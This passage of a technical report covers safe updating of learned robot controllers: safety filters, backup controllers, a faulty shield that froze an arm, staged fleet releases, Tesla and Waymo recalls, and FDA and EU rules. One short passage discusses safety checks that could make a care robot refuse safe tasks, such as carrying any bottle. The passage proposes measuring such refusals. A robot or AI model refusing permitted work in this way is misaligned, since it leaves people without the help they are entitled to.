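For a base driving at speed $v$ towards a forbidden area, $h$ can be the remaining distance, so $\dot h=-v$ and the rule becomes $v\le\alpha h$. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the filter leaves a 1.5 m/s command unchanged at 2 m from the area and cuts it to 0.5 m/s at 0.5 m.

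The filter also works only if the base can brake hard enough to follow the rule. Following it requires a deceleration of up to $\alpha v=1.5$ m/s², which the base can manage when empty but not with the heavy load. With that load, engineers would have to lower $\alpha$ to 0.8 or less, and the filter would start slowing the base from about 1.9 m away instead of 1.5 m. These figures leave out the braking delay, which would require an extra margin.

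If the robot ends up inside the forbidden area, $h$ is negative and the rule requires $\dot h$ to be positive, so the filter allows only commands that move the robot out.

A filter preserves more of the new version's behaviour than a complete takeover does, but it can leave a robot stuck. If a policy keeps steering the robot towards a box on the far side of a forbidden area, the filter may keep stopping the robot at the edge. Sometimes no command satisfies every rule, for instance when people approach from both sides, so engineers have to decide in advance what the robot should do in those cases.

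### Learning inside the limits

In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao, Sha and colleagues (2024) used Simplex to let a four-legged robot keep learning while it walked. The robot started with a policy trained in a simulator and continued to train it on the real machine. Whenever $V$ reached 0.65, a backup controller took over for ten steps.

The backup's commands then replaced the policy's unsafe ones in the training data, so the policy could learn from each intervention. The backup ran continuously, so a command was ready when control switched. It used a physics model and the latest sensor readings to recompute its control law, usually within 10 to 40 milliseconds.

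Cao and colleagues prove that this backup keeps the robot inside the envelope whatever the learned policy does. The proof assumes a bound on how much the physics model's error can vary between nearby states. If the error varies more than that on the real robot, the guarantee no longer applies.

In the test on the real robot, the researchers set a target walking speed of 0.35 m/s, although the policy had trained at 0.6 m/s, and ran 20 episodes of 15 seconds each. They concluded that the policy was unsafe both when installed straight from the simulator and after practising on the robot for 20 episodes without a backup.

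With the backup on, the robot stayed within its limits in the first episode, before the policy had time to adapt. This result is the most relevant to updates because a newly installed version hasn't had time to adapt either. When the researchers turned the backup off in the twentieth episode, after about five minutes of practice, the policy walked safely on its own.

The paper presents these results in graphs of selected episodes and in videos, and does not count failures. Even if all 20 episodes were free of violations, the true failure rate could still be up to about 14% per episode. The case for the method therefore rests mostly on the proof and its assumption about the physics model.

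Many earlier designs used a backup controller with a fixed model. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) note that such a backup becomes unreliable when the ground no longer matches the model, for example after freezing rain. Their backup updates its model from current sensor data each time it takes over. They also require it to return the robot to a state in which the learned policy can resume. Otherwise the backup could keep control indefinitely, and the robot would stay safe but not improve at its task.

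*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) measured both safety and performance on a simulated four-legged robot that had to pass four waypoints on uneven ground with moving obstacles and unexpected ice. The paper compared its method with four others and with the backup controller alone, using the versions reached after 4,500 training episodes.

| Method | Waypoints passed | Outcome | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
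| CLF-DRL: learning with a stability-based reward | 0 | Fell | – | – |
| Phy-DRL: learning combined with a physics model | 1 | Collided | – | – |
| Runtime assurance: learning with a fixed backup | 2 | Fell | – | – |
| Neural Simplex: learning with a fixed backup | 2 | Collided | – | – |
| Updated backup alone | 4 | Finished | 55.5 s | 26,818 J |
| Learning with the updated backup | 4 | Finished | 45.3 s | 21,742 J |

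Learning within the limits cut the time to finish the course by 18% and the energy used by 19% compared with the backup alone. Average power was nearly the same, so almost all the energy saving came from finishing sooner. This is direct evidence that a robot can improve inside limits that do not depend on its current policy. The comparison doesn't show how much more the robot could have improved without the limits, because neither method that learned without a backup finished the course.

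The table gives one outcome for each method and no measure of how much repeated runs would vary, so the 18% gain is a rough figure and the order of the four failed methods is nearly meaningless.

Mao and colleagues also tested a real robot with disturbances that were absent from its policy's training. They kicked it, pushed it sideways, dropped loads of about 1.8 kg on its back and added random errors to the policy's commands. A real fault also interrupted its computer. The robot stayed safe in the three combinations of disturbances they demonstrated. If the physics model becomes too inaccurate for the proof to apply, extra code estimates the error and adds a correction, so safety then depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

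In a simulated pole-balancing task, the backup rarely took over after 50 episodes of learning. Manufacturers could use the takeover rate to compare versions. If the current version triggers the backup once an hour and a candidate triggers it five times an hour, the robot may avoid accidents with either, but the candidate depends more on the backup. A check that counted only accidents would miss this regression.

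The three studies share several authors and all concern walking or balancing, where height, heading and speed describe much of the danger. A trusted backup would be harder to build for an arm that handles glasses, because the recoverable region would depend on the grip, the glass and whatever is underneath. Letting go or freezing may be the wrong response.

### A shield that stopped the robot

*Learning Without Losing Identity*, the early version of Qin and colleagues' study of skill modules, describes a safety shield that enforced limits by checking every command for a simulated robot arm. To encourage unsafe shortcuts, the researchers added a reward for finishing tasks in less than 60% of the usual time. Unsafe actions occurred in 11.8% of episodes without the shield and in none with it. Each check took 2.3 milliseconds.

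The paper's conclusion gives zero safety violations and a 91.3% success rate in the same sentence, but those figures came from separate experiments. The paper gives no success rate for the safety experiment, in which a shield that cancelled every command would also have had zero violations.

In the revised paper, Qin and colleagues report that their shield did nearly that. They had set up a forbidden zone 10 cm wide at the centre of the workspace, and the code added an 8 cm margin on every side. The arm had to pass through the resulting 26 cm zone to do its work. Whenever the arm was inside, the shield replaced its entire command with zero.

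The shield was tested by running 50 episodes of each task, both with and without it, and inserting commands to move too fast, toward the nearest edge of the workspace, or sharply downward.

| Task | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Commands cancelled in the zone | Success without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Place an object | 9,165 | 70 | 97.9% | 0% / 0% |
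| Stack two objects | 10,072 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% / 0% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 8,469 | 152 | 98.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Put three objects in bins | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Insert a peg with two arms | 6,099 | 3,973 | 75.1% | 2% / 0% |

On the five one-armed tasks, the shield removed 98.2% to 100% of violations, mostly because the arm hardly moved. An arm inside the zone couldn't leave, because the shield also cancelled commands to move out. A filter based on the barrier rule above would have let the arm out, though a zone in the middle of the workspace would still have obstructed the arm's work.

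The success rates are weak evidence about the shield. The robot completed none of the five one-armed tasks even without the shield, and four of those tests used untrained skills. On the two-armed task, success fell from 2% to zero with the shield, a difference of one episode in 50. The share of cancelled commands is strong evidence, because no controller could do useful work with at least three quarters of its commands set to zero.

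On the two-armed task, the shield removed only 34.9% of violations. It monitored just the first arm's position, so it missed unsafe movements by the second. It also could not detect the arms pressing against each other. The settings listed a force limit of 20 newtons, but the code never measured contact force. It multiplied the size of the movement command by 15 and compared the result with 20, so the force limit acted as a second speed limit.

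Qin and colleagues found another fault in the original safety evaluation. The program never passed the arm's position to the shield, which used the default coordinates (0, 0, 0) instead. That point lay inside the forbidden zone, so the shield blocked every command wherever the arm was. The tests in the table used the arm's real position, so they show that the misplaced zone alone was enough to paralyse the robot.

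These faults didn't affect the study's tests of its promotion gate and rollback detector, because those tests ran without the shield. The researchers expect that moving the zone and supplying the right position would take an afternoon. However, they haven't tested a repaired shield, so the study doesn't show how much work a robot could do under limits that function properly.

### Scoring safety and work together

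Suppose engineers test three sets of limits with the same controller and get these results in 100 attempts each:

| | Completed | Included a violation | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 80 | 12 | 71 |
| Well-placed limits | 76 | 1 | 75 |
| Limits that freeze the robot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting the attempts that the robot completes without a violation favours the well-placed limits. Counting only violations would lead engineers to choose the limits that freeze the robot, and counting only completed tasks would lead them to choose no limits. They still need to report violations separately, because the combined count would treat a scratched box and an injured worker alike.

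Qin and colleagues recommend testing limits on movements known to be good before testing them on attacks. For a robot in service, the incumbent's logs can provide those movements. Engineers can run the logged positions and commands through the limits and count how often the software would have intervened. If it would have stopped the arm during thousands of successful grasps, either the limits are misplaced or those grasps were riskier than anyone realised. This check needs no robot time and would have revealed the misplaced zone almost immediately if the logs had included one successful task.

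The same check is useful when engineers change the limits. A tighter limit may be justified after an accident, but it can undo improvements from earlier updates. Engineers could estimate this loss early by running logs from several versions through the proposed limit. They would then have to run the robot to find out whether its policy can handle the interventions.

### Harms that motion limits cannot express

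A robot can move slowly and gently and still do something dangerous, such as handing one patient's medicine to another or putting a bottle of bleach among the drinks. A limit on speed or force would allow either action. Such a limit also wouldn't help if the robot failed to act, for example by not reporting a gas leak it had been sent to look for.

Semantic safety concerns whether the intended result is dangerous or inappropriate. Operational safety concerns whether this robot may perform the action at this site, at this time and under the current procedure. For example, opening a door may be harmless during the day but forbidden at night, even though the movement is the same. Ando separates both from runtime checks on the robot's path and from physical limits such as emergency stops.

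Ando proposes that a learned model send a structured request instead of a direct command. The request would state the intended result, the conditions that must hold, the limits on movement and what to do if a check fails. It would also record the model's version and expire after a short time, such as 500 milliseconds, so that the robot doesn't act on an outdated view of the room. Separate software could approve, change or reject the request, and the robot's own controller would keep final authority to stop the robot. The paper includes no experiments, so it is unclear how many harmful requests these checks would catch.

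These checks could also make a robot refuse too much. A care robot that refused to carry any bottle would never deliver bleach by mistake, but it couldn't bring anyone water. Ando suggests measuring, among other things, how often a robot rejects unsafe instructions and how often it refuses safe ones.

Checks on meaning, such as whether a bottle contains bleach, are harder to keep independent of updates than a speed limit. They probably need a learned perception model, which engineers will want to retrain when products and labels change. Each new version of the check could lose abilities, as any other learned part of the controller could, so it would need its own tests and promotion gate.

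## Fleet releases, rare accidents and legal approval

Some faults are too rare to find by testing one robot. If a new version injures someone once every 10,000 hours of work on average, a robot working ten hours a day would take almost three years, on average, to reveal the fault. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would reveal it in about a day, but everyone working near them would be exposed to the fault.

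### Widening a release in steps

A canary release starts with a few robots, often the manufacturer's own or those of customers who volunteered, and widens if nothing goes wrong. Volunteers may be more careful than other customers or have easier work, so good results at their sites may not hold elsewhere. In the next step, engineers can install the new version on randomly chosen robots within each site. Both versions then work in the same aisles on the same shifts, so differences between warehouses don't bias the comparison.

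Engineers also need to decide in advance which events to count. Failed tasks and calls for human help are common enough to compare with the same statistical tests as a promotion gate uses. Serious events are too rare for these tests, so the usual rule is to stop the release after a single one and investigate.

Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 robots that each work ten hours a day, and it expands a release tenfold every three days. The last column gives the rate of harm the manufacturer can rule out with 95% confidence if no harm has occurred.

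| Robots | Days at this step | Total hours so far | Harm is rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 300 | 1 in 100 hours |
| 100 | 3 | 3,300 | 1 in 1,100 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 | 33,300 | 1 in 11,100 hours |

Increasing the number of robots tenfold at each step is fairly risky. A version that causes harm once every 200 hours on average has a 22% chance of causing none in its first 300 hours. On 100 robots, it would then cause harm about five times a day. Doubling the number of robots at each step would be safer but would delay a good update for most of the fleet.

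A small first step mainly helps by limiting the harm done before anyone reacts. If a version causes harm once in 1,000 hours, the first event comes after 1,000 robot-hours on average, whether 20 robots or 1,000 are running it. But if people take two days to report the event and stop the release, 1,000 robots would cause about 20 more events in that time, while 20 robots would probably cause none.

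### Why weekly releases outrun the evidence

If harm occurs at an average rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$, engineers need enough hours to make this chance 5%:

$$e^{-rT}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\frac{\ln 20}{r}\approx\frac{3}{r}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a version meets a limit of one event in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without an event. A hundred canary robots working ten hours a day reach that total in 30 days. If the manufacturer releases a new version every week, the canary robots run each version for only 7,000 hours in total, and a week without an event gives only 50% confidence that the version meets the limit.

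The manufacturer could finish in a week with about 430 canary robots, while a customer with ten robots would need 300 days. Larger fleets can therefore update more often with the same evidence about each version, but they expose more people to the new version while collecting that evidence.

A version that meets the safety limit can easily fail this test. One that is twice as safe as the limit requires has only a 22% chance of running for 30,000 hours without an event, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one event does occur, the manufacturer needs about 47,000 hours in total to support the same claim.

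The calculation also assumes that the hours are independent and resemble the robots' future work. A hundred robots in similar warehouses may all go a month without encountering the same dangerous situation, and their 30,000 hours are then much weaker evidence of safety than they seem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem with a conservative statistical method.

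Near misses provide evidence sooner than injuries do. If the incumbent has one near miss per 100 hours, a hundred robots running it would have about ten a day, and a candidate that doubled the rate would usually stand out within two days. But near misses may not predict injuries. A new version could brake hard less often because it drives more smoothly, or because it no longer detects people in its way.

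### How much an old version's record is worth

Engineers usually start with some evidence about a new version because they know how the previous one performed. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much of that evidence can carry over to the new version. They study software that either works or fails each time it is needed, like a robot's emergency stop.

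Suppose engineers know that the old version fails with probability $p$ and are confident to degree $c$ that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new version fails just as often as the old one if they are right and every time if they are wrong. Its expected failure probability is then

$$c\,p+(1-c)=1-c(1-p)$$

With $p=0.001$ and $c=0.9$, this is about 10%, a hundred times the old version's rate. That is far too pessimistic for most real updates, and a few successful uses of the new version correct most of the overestimate. The next table comes from a similar example, in which engineers are 99% sure that the old version fails at most once in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that the new one is no worse.

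| Uses of the new version without a failure | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The old record therefore lets engineers quickly make almost the same claim for the new version as for the old one. However, more testing never brings the figure below 0.1%, because these beliefs don't rule out that both versions fail once in 1,000 uses. To go lower, engineers need to know more about the old version, such as a reason to believe that it has no faults. They could have such a reason for a small program that shuts down a reactor, but hardly for a learned policy.

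Littlewood and colleagues also warn against starting with the old version's estimated failure probability and updating it with tests of the new version. This shortcut can give too low an estimate, although it seems cautious when engineers are certain that the new version is no worse. In one of the paper's examples, the old version's failure probability averages about 0.1%. After 10,000 successful uses of the new version, the shortcut gives about 0.008%, but the worst case is 0.014%.

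The shortcut is optimistic because it assumes that any bad new version would be bad enough for tests to have already exposed it. A new version can be better than a poor predecessor and still have a fault just rare enough to escape the tests.

The same reasoning applies over several releases. Suppose a manufacturer is 95% sure that its current version meets a safety limit, and 98% sure each week that the next version is no worse. In the worst case, its confidence falls to 93% after one release and 85% after five, unless it also gathers safety evidence from the new versions.

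All of this depends on a justified value for $c$. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest basing it on how often similar changes have made earlier systems worse. This would be hard for robot manufacturers when the harm is rare, because they seldom know the accident rates of their earlier versions either. Passing a promotion gate doesn't justify a value for $c$, since a candidate that packs more boxes could still injure people more often.

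The strength of a claim that an update is an improvement also depends on the kind of change. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop the robot safely, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. Salako and colleagues regard this as a strong basis for claiming improvement, though not a perfect one. A bug fix is a weaker basis, because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. A retrained policy is probably weaker still, since retraining can change behaviour in situations unrelated to the new data.

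In one example, a company wants 95% confidence that its self-driving car causes less than one fatal event in 100 million miles. With no prior evidence, it would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal event. If it starts out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than this target, it would need to drive 75.5 million miles without one.

A record from an earlier version, or from another city, can further reduce the number of new miles needed, possibly to zero. In this model, however, a very long record eventually increases that number, because the longer the old version runs without an accident, the closer to perfect it appears and the harder it is to match. The worst case is then that only the old version was excellent, unless engineers can show that their confidence in the new version holds however good the old one was.

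Some safety standards avoid the problem by not allowing evidence to carry over from one version to the next. Under IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics and software, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider it a reasonable objection that this discards useful evidence, but the rule does protect against manufacturers who call every update an improvement.

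### A fault that drivers noticed overnight

Cars are the best-documented fleets, because US manufacturers must file a history of each safety recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) contains Tesla's account of 10.3, a faulty driver-assistance release.

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent the release to customers in its early-access programme. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it restored earlier software, switched off the warnings and emergency braking, or did both.

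That evening, engineers found the cause. When a car came out of a standby mode, its two computer chips could lose contact with each other. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and sometimes miscalculated the speed of other vehicles. Tesla tested a fix overnight, began installing it on Monday morning and decided on a recall on Tuesday. It had received 39 reports from customers and knew of no crashes.

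Detection took less than a day because the fault was fairly common and easy for drivers to notice. Even so, a small canary release might not have caught it. The recall covered 11,728 cars, so the 39 reports came to about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, a release to 100 cars would have had a 28% chance of producing at least one report over the same period. A 95% chance would have required about 900 cars.

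Tesla's quick response also left some cars without automatic emergency braking until they received the new software. A robot manufacturer that switches off a faulty safeguard faces the same problem. It may be better to stop the robot, though this is much easier with robots in a warehouse than with cars that thousands of people need.

Drivers can report only what seems wrong to them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) concerns another Tesla release, from October 2020, which was designed to let cars roll through some stops. Tesla decided to recall it 15 months later, after two meetings with the regulator. A monitor that compared the cars with their intended behaviour would not have detected the problem, because the cars were behaving as intended.

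### A fault that took weeks to find

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver who might notice a problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault that sometimes made them drive past a stopped school bus while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, even though they had first slowed or stopped for it.

The fault came from a change in one part of the software that affected another. Waymo had earlier programmed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. Its release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove off.

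Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known event took place on 22 September. Field monitoring detected it, but Waymo linked it to the fault only later. In October, engineers noticed that the cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee approved a correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed the correction in stages between 5 and 17 November, and on 2 December it decided to recall the 3,067 affected vehicles.

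The decision to send out the correction therefore came 38 days after the first known event, and updating every car took another 18. Nobody was hit, but the company knows of 12 traffic citations related to the fault. The last was on 14 November, nine days after the correction began to go out. Releasing a safety fix in steps protects against a faulty fix but leaves the original fault on the remaining cars for longer. When the fault is known and the fix is narrow, a manufacturer can usually justify larger steps.

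*Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that in September a television station in Atlanta broadcast a video of a Waymo car passing a school bus, and that NHTSA opened an investigation a month later.

The correction may not have been enough. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports another incident on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update. It is unclear whether the same fault caused it. NHTSA asked Waymo whether the recall was sufficient.

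When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Even if that is right, an average over all driving is little help in detecting a regression in one uncommon situation.

### Restricting where a robot works

A manufacturer can sometimes reduce a risk before new software is ready by restricting where and when its robots operate. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into the water. The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if they risked encountering floodwater on higher-speed roads. It was still developing the final correction when it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) with NHTSA in May.

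The Texas school district had asked for a similar restriction. It wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company had fixed the fault. Waymo refused, according to CBT News. Restrictions work best when people can predict the dangerous situation, and school hours are much easier to predict than floods.

The flooding recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have been present for four years before one event revealed it. Comparing a new version with an old one would not have found the fault, because both would have had it. A canary release can detect what an update makes worse, but finding older faults requires testing the situations that trigger them.

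Both Waymo faults involved rare driving situations. Engineers can test such situations deliberately before a release, which may teach them more than thousands of hours of ordinary driving. But they have to think of each situation first, and few people would guess that a better method of predicting traffic could make a car pass a school bus.

### Approving changes in advance

Both Tesla and Waymo installed their corrections before deciding on a recall. US vehicle law generally lets manufacturers certify their own products and requires them to correct safety defects afterwards. Where the law requires approval before sale, regulators have to decide which updates need new approval.

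The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise planned changes to medical devices, including medical robots, in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, what results they must achieve, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

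The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covers changes significant enough that they would otherwise need a new submission. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

For example, the maker of a surgical robot could plan to retrain its instrument-recognition network on images from more hospitals. Under the plan, the maker could release a new version only if it reached a stated accuracy on a test set not used in training. The plan could not cover a change that made the robot suitable for a different kind of treatment, because that would alter its intended use.

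In effect, the regulator approves a promotion gate instead of each version that passes it. This works well for properties that engineers can measure in a few days, such as accuracy. If a company updates its robots weekly, the plan can't require proof that each version causes harm less than once in 10,000 hours. It could instead require staged release and monitoring, or a minimum time between versions.

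### The European rules for machines

Most industrial robots in the European Union will come under the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023). The regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, as the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

Under the new law, a "substantial modification" makes a machine subject to a fresh assessment. The modification can be physical or digital, so a software update can count, but it has to meet several conditions:

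- It comes after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes certain new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

An update that the manufacturer planned is therefore not a substantial modification. This gives manufacturers freedom to update their robots similar to what an FDA plan allows, but with less outside control, because they assess most machines themselves. They must still consider planned changes in the original risk assessment, and they remain responsible if the updated robot is unsafe.

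The last condition also leaves out some unplanned changes that matter. For example, the grasping module that closed its gripper with 40% more force increased a risk, but it might not have made a new guard or protective device necessary. In that case, the change would not be a substantial modification even if the manufacturer had not planned it.

| Change to the robot | FDA plan | EU machinery rules |
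|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining that passes the planned tests | No new submission | Not a substantial modification |
| Unplanned change that raises a risk and needs a new guard tied into the safety controls | New submission | Substantial modification |
| Unplanned change that raises a risk but needs no new protection | New submission if it could significantly affect safety | Not a substantial modification |

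The rules are stricter for machine learning that performs a safety function, such as a network that detects people and stops the robot. The law requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", one of six categories of machinery listed in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The requirement also covers such systems when manufacturers build them into a machine, but not the rest of the machine.

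When an outside body has certified a design, the manufacturer generally has to report changes that could affect the design's compliance and get additional approval for them. Planning a change in advance therefore doesn't always avoid a review.

A network that keeps learning on the robot is clearly "self-evolving". It is less clear whether the term covers the many robots that run a frozen network, which the manufacturer retrains elsewhere and replaces every few weeks. These robots' behaviour may change just as much over a year, but each version of the network stays fixed while it is in use.

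The Machinery Regulation also limits what a robot may learn. Neither the robot nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving control system must not take the robot outside its defined task and space. Each version of safety software installed after sale must stay in the robot's records for five years after installation. An investigator could therefore find out which version was running at the time of an accident, but the rule doesn't clearly cover a grasping policy that performs no safety function.

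### A provision that no longer covers machines

Article 43 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is closer to the FDA's plans. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning in use, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the current law.

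That provision would have applied to some robots, but the EU changed the law in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply directly, and Article 43 is not among them. The change was meant to spare manufacturers from following two overlapping sets of rules.

Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect. These include risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but again not Article 43.

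Manufacturers could therefore have to document planned changes without getting the exemption that originally went with them. The Commission might still add a similar exemption, and the machinery law still has its own exception for planned changes. EUROGIP notes that much depends on what the Commission writes. Until the Commission does so, a company that plans to retrain a safety function regularly can't be sure which updates will need outside approval.

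Customers who retrain their own robots risk taking on the manufacturer's legal duties. Suppose a warehouse operator fine-tunes a robot to carry much heavier loads, which its manufacturer never planned for. If the robot then needs additional measures to keep it from tipping over, the change is a substantial modification. The operator legally becomes the manufacturer of the modified robot and has to assess it and declare that it complies with the law.
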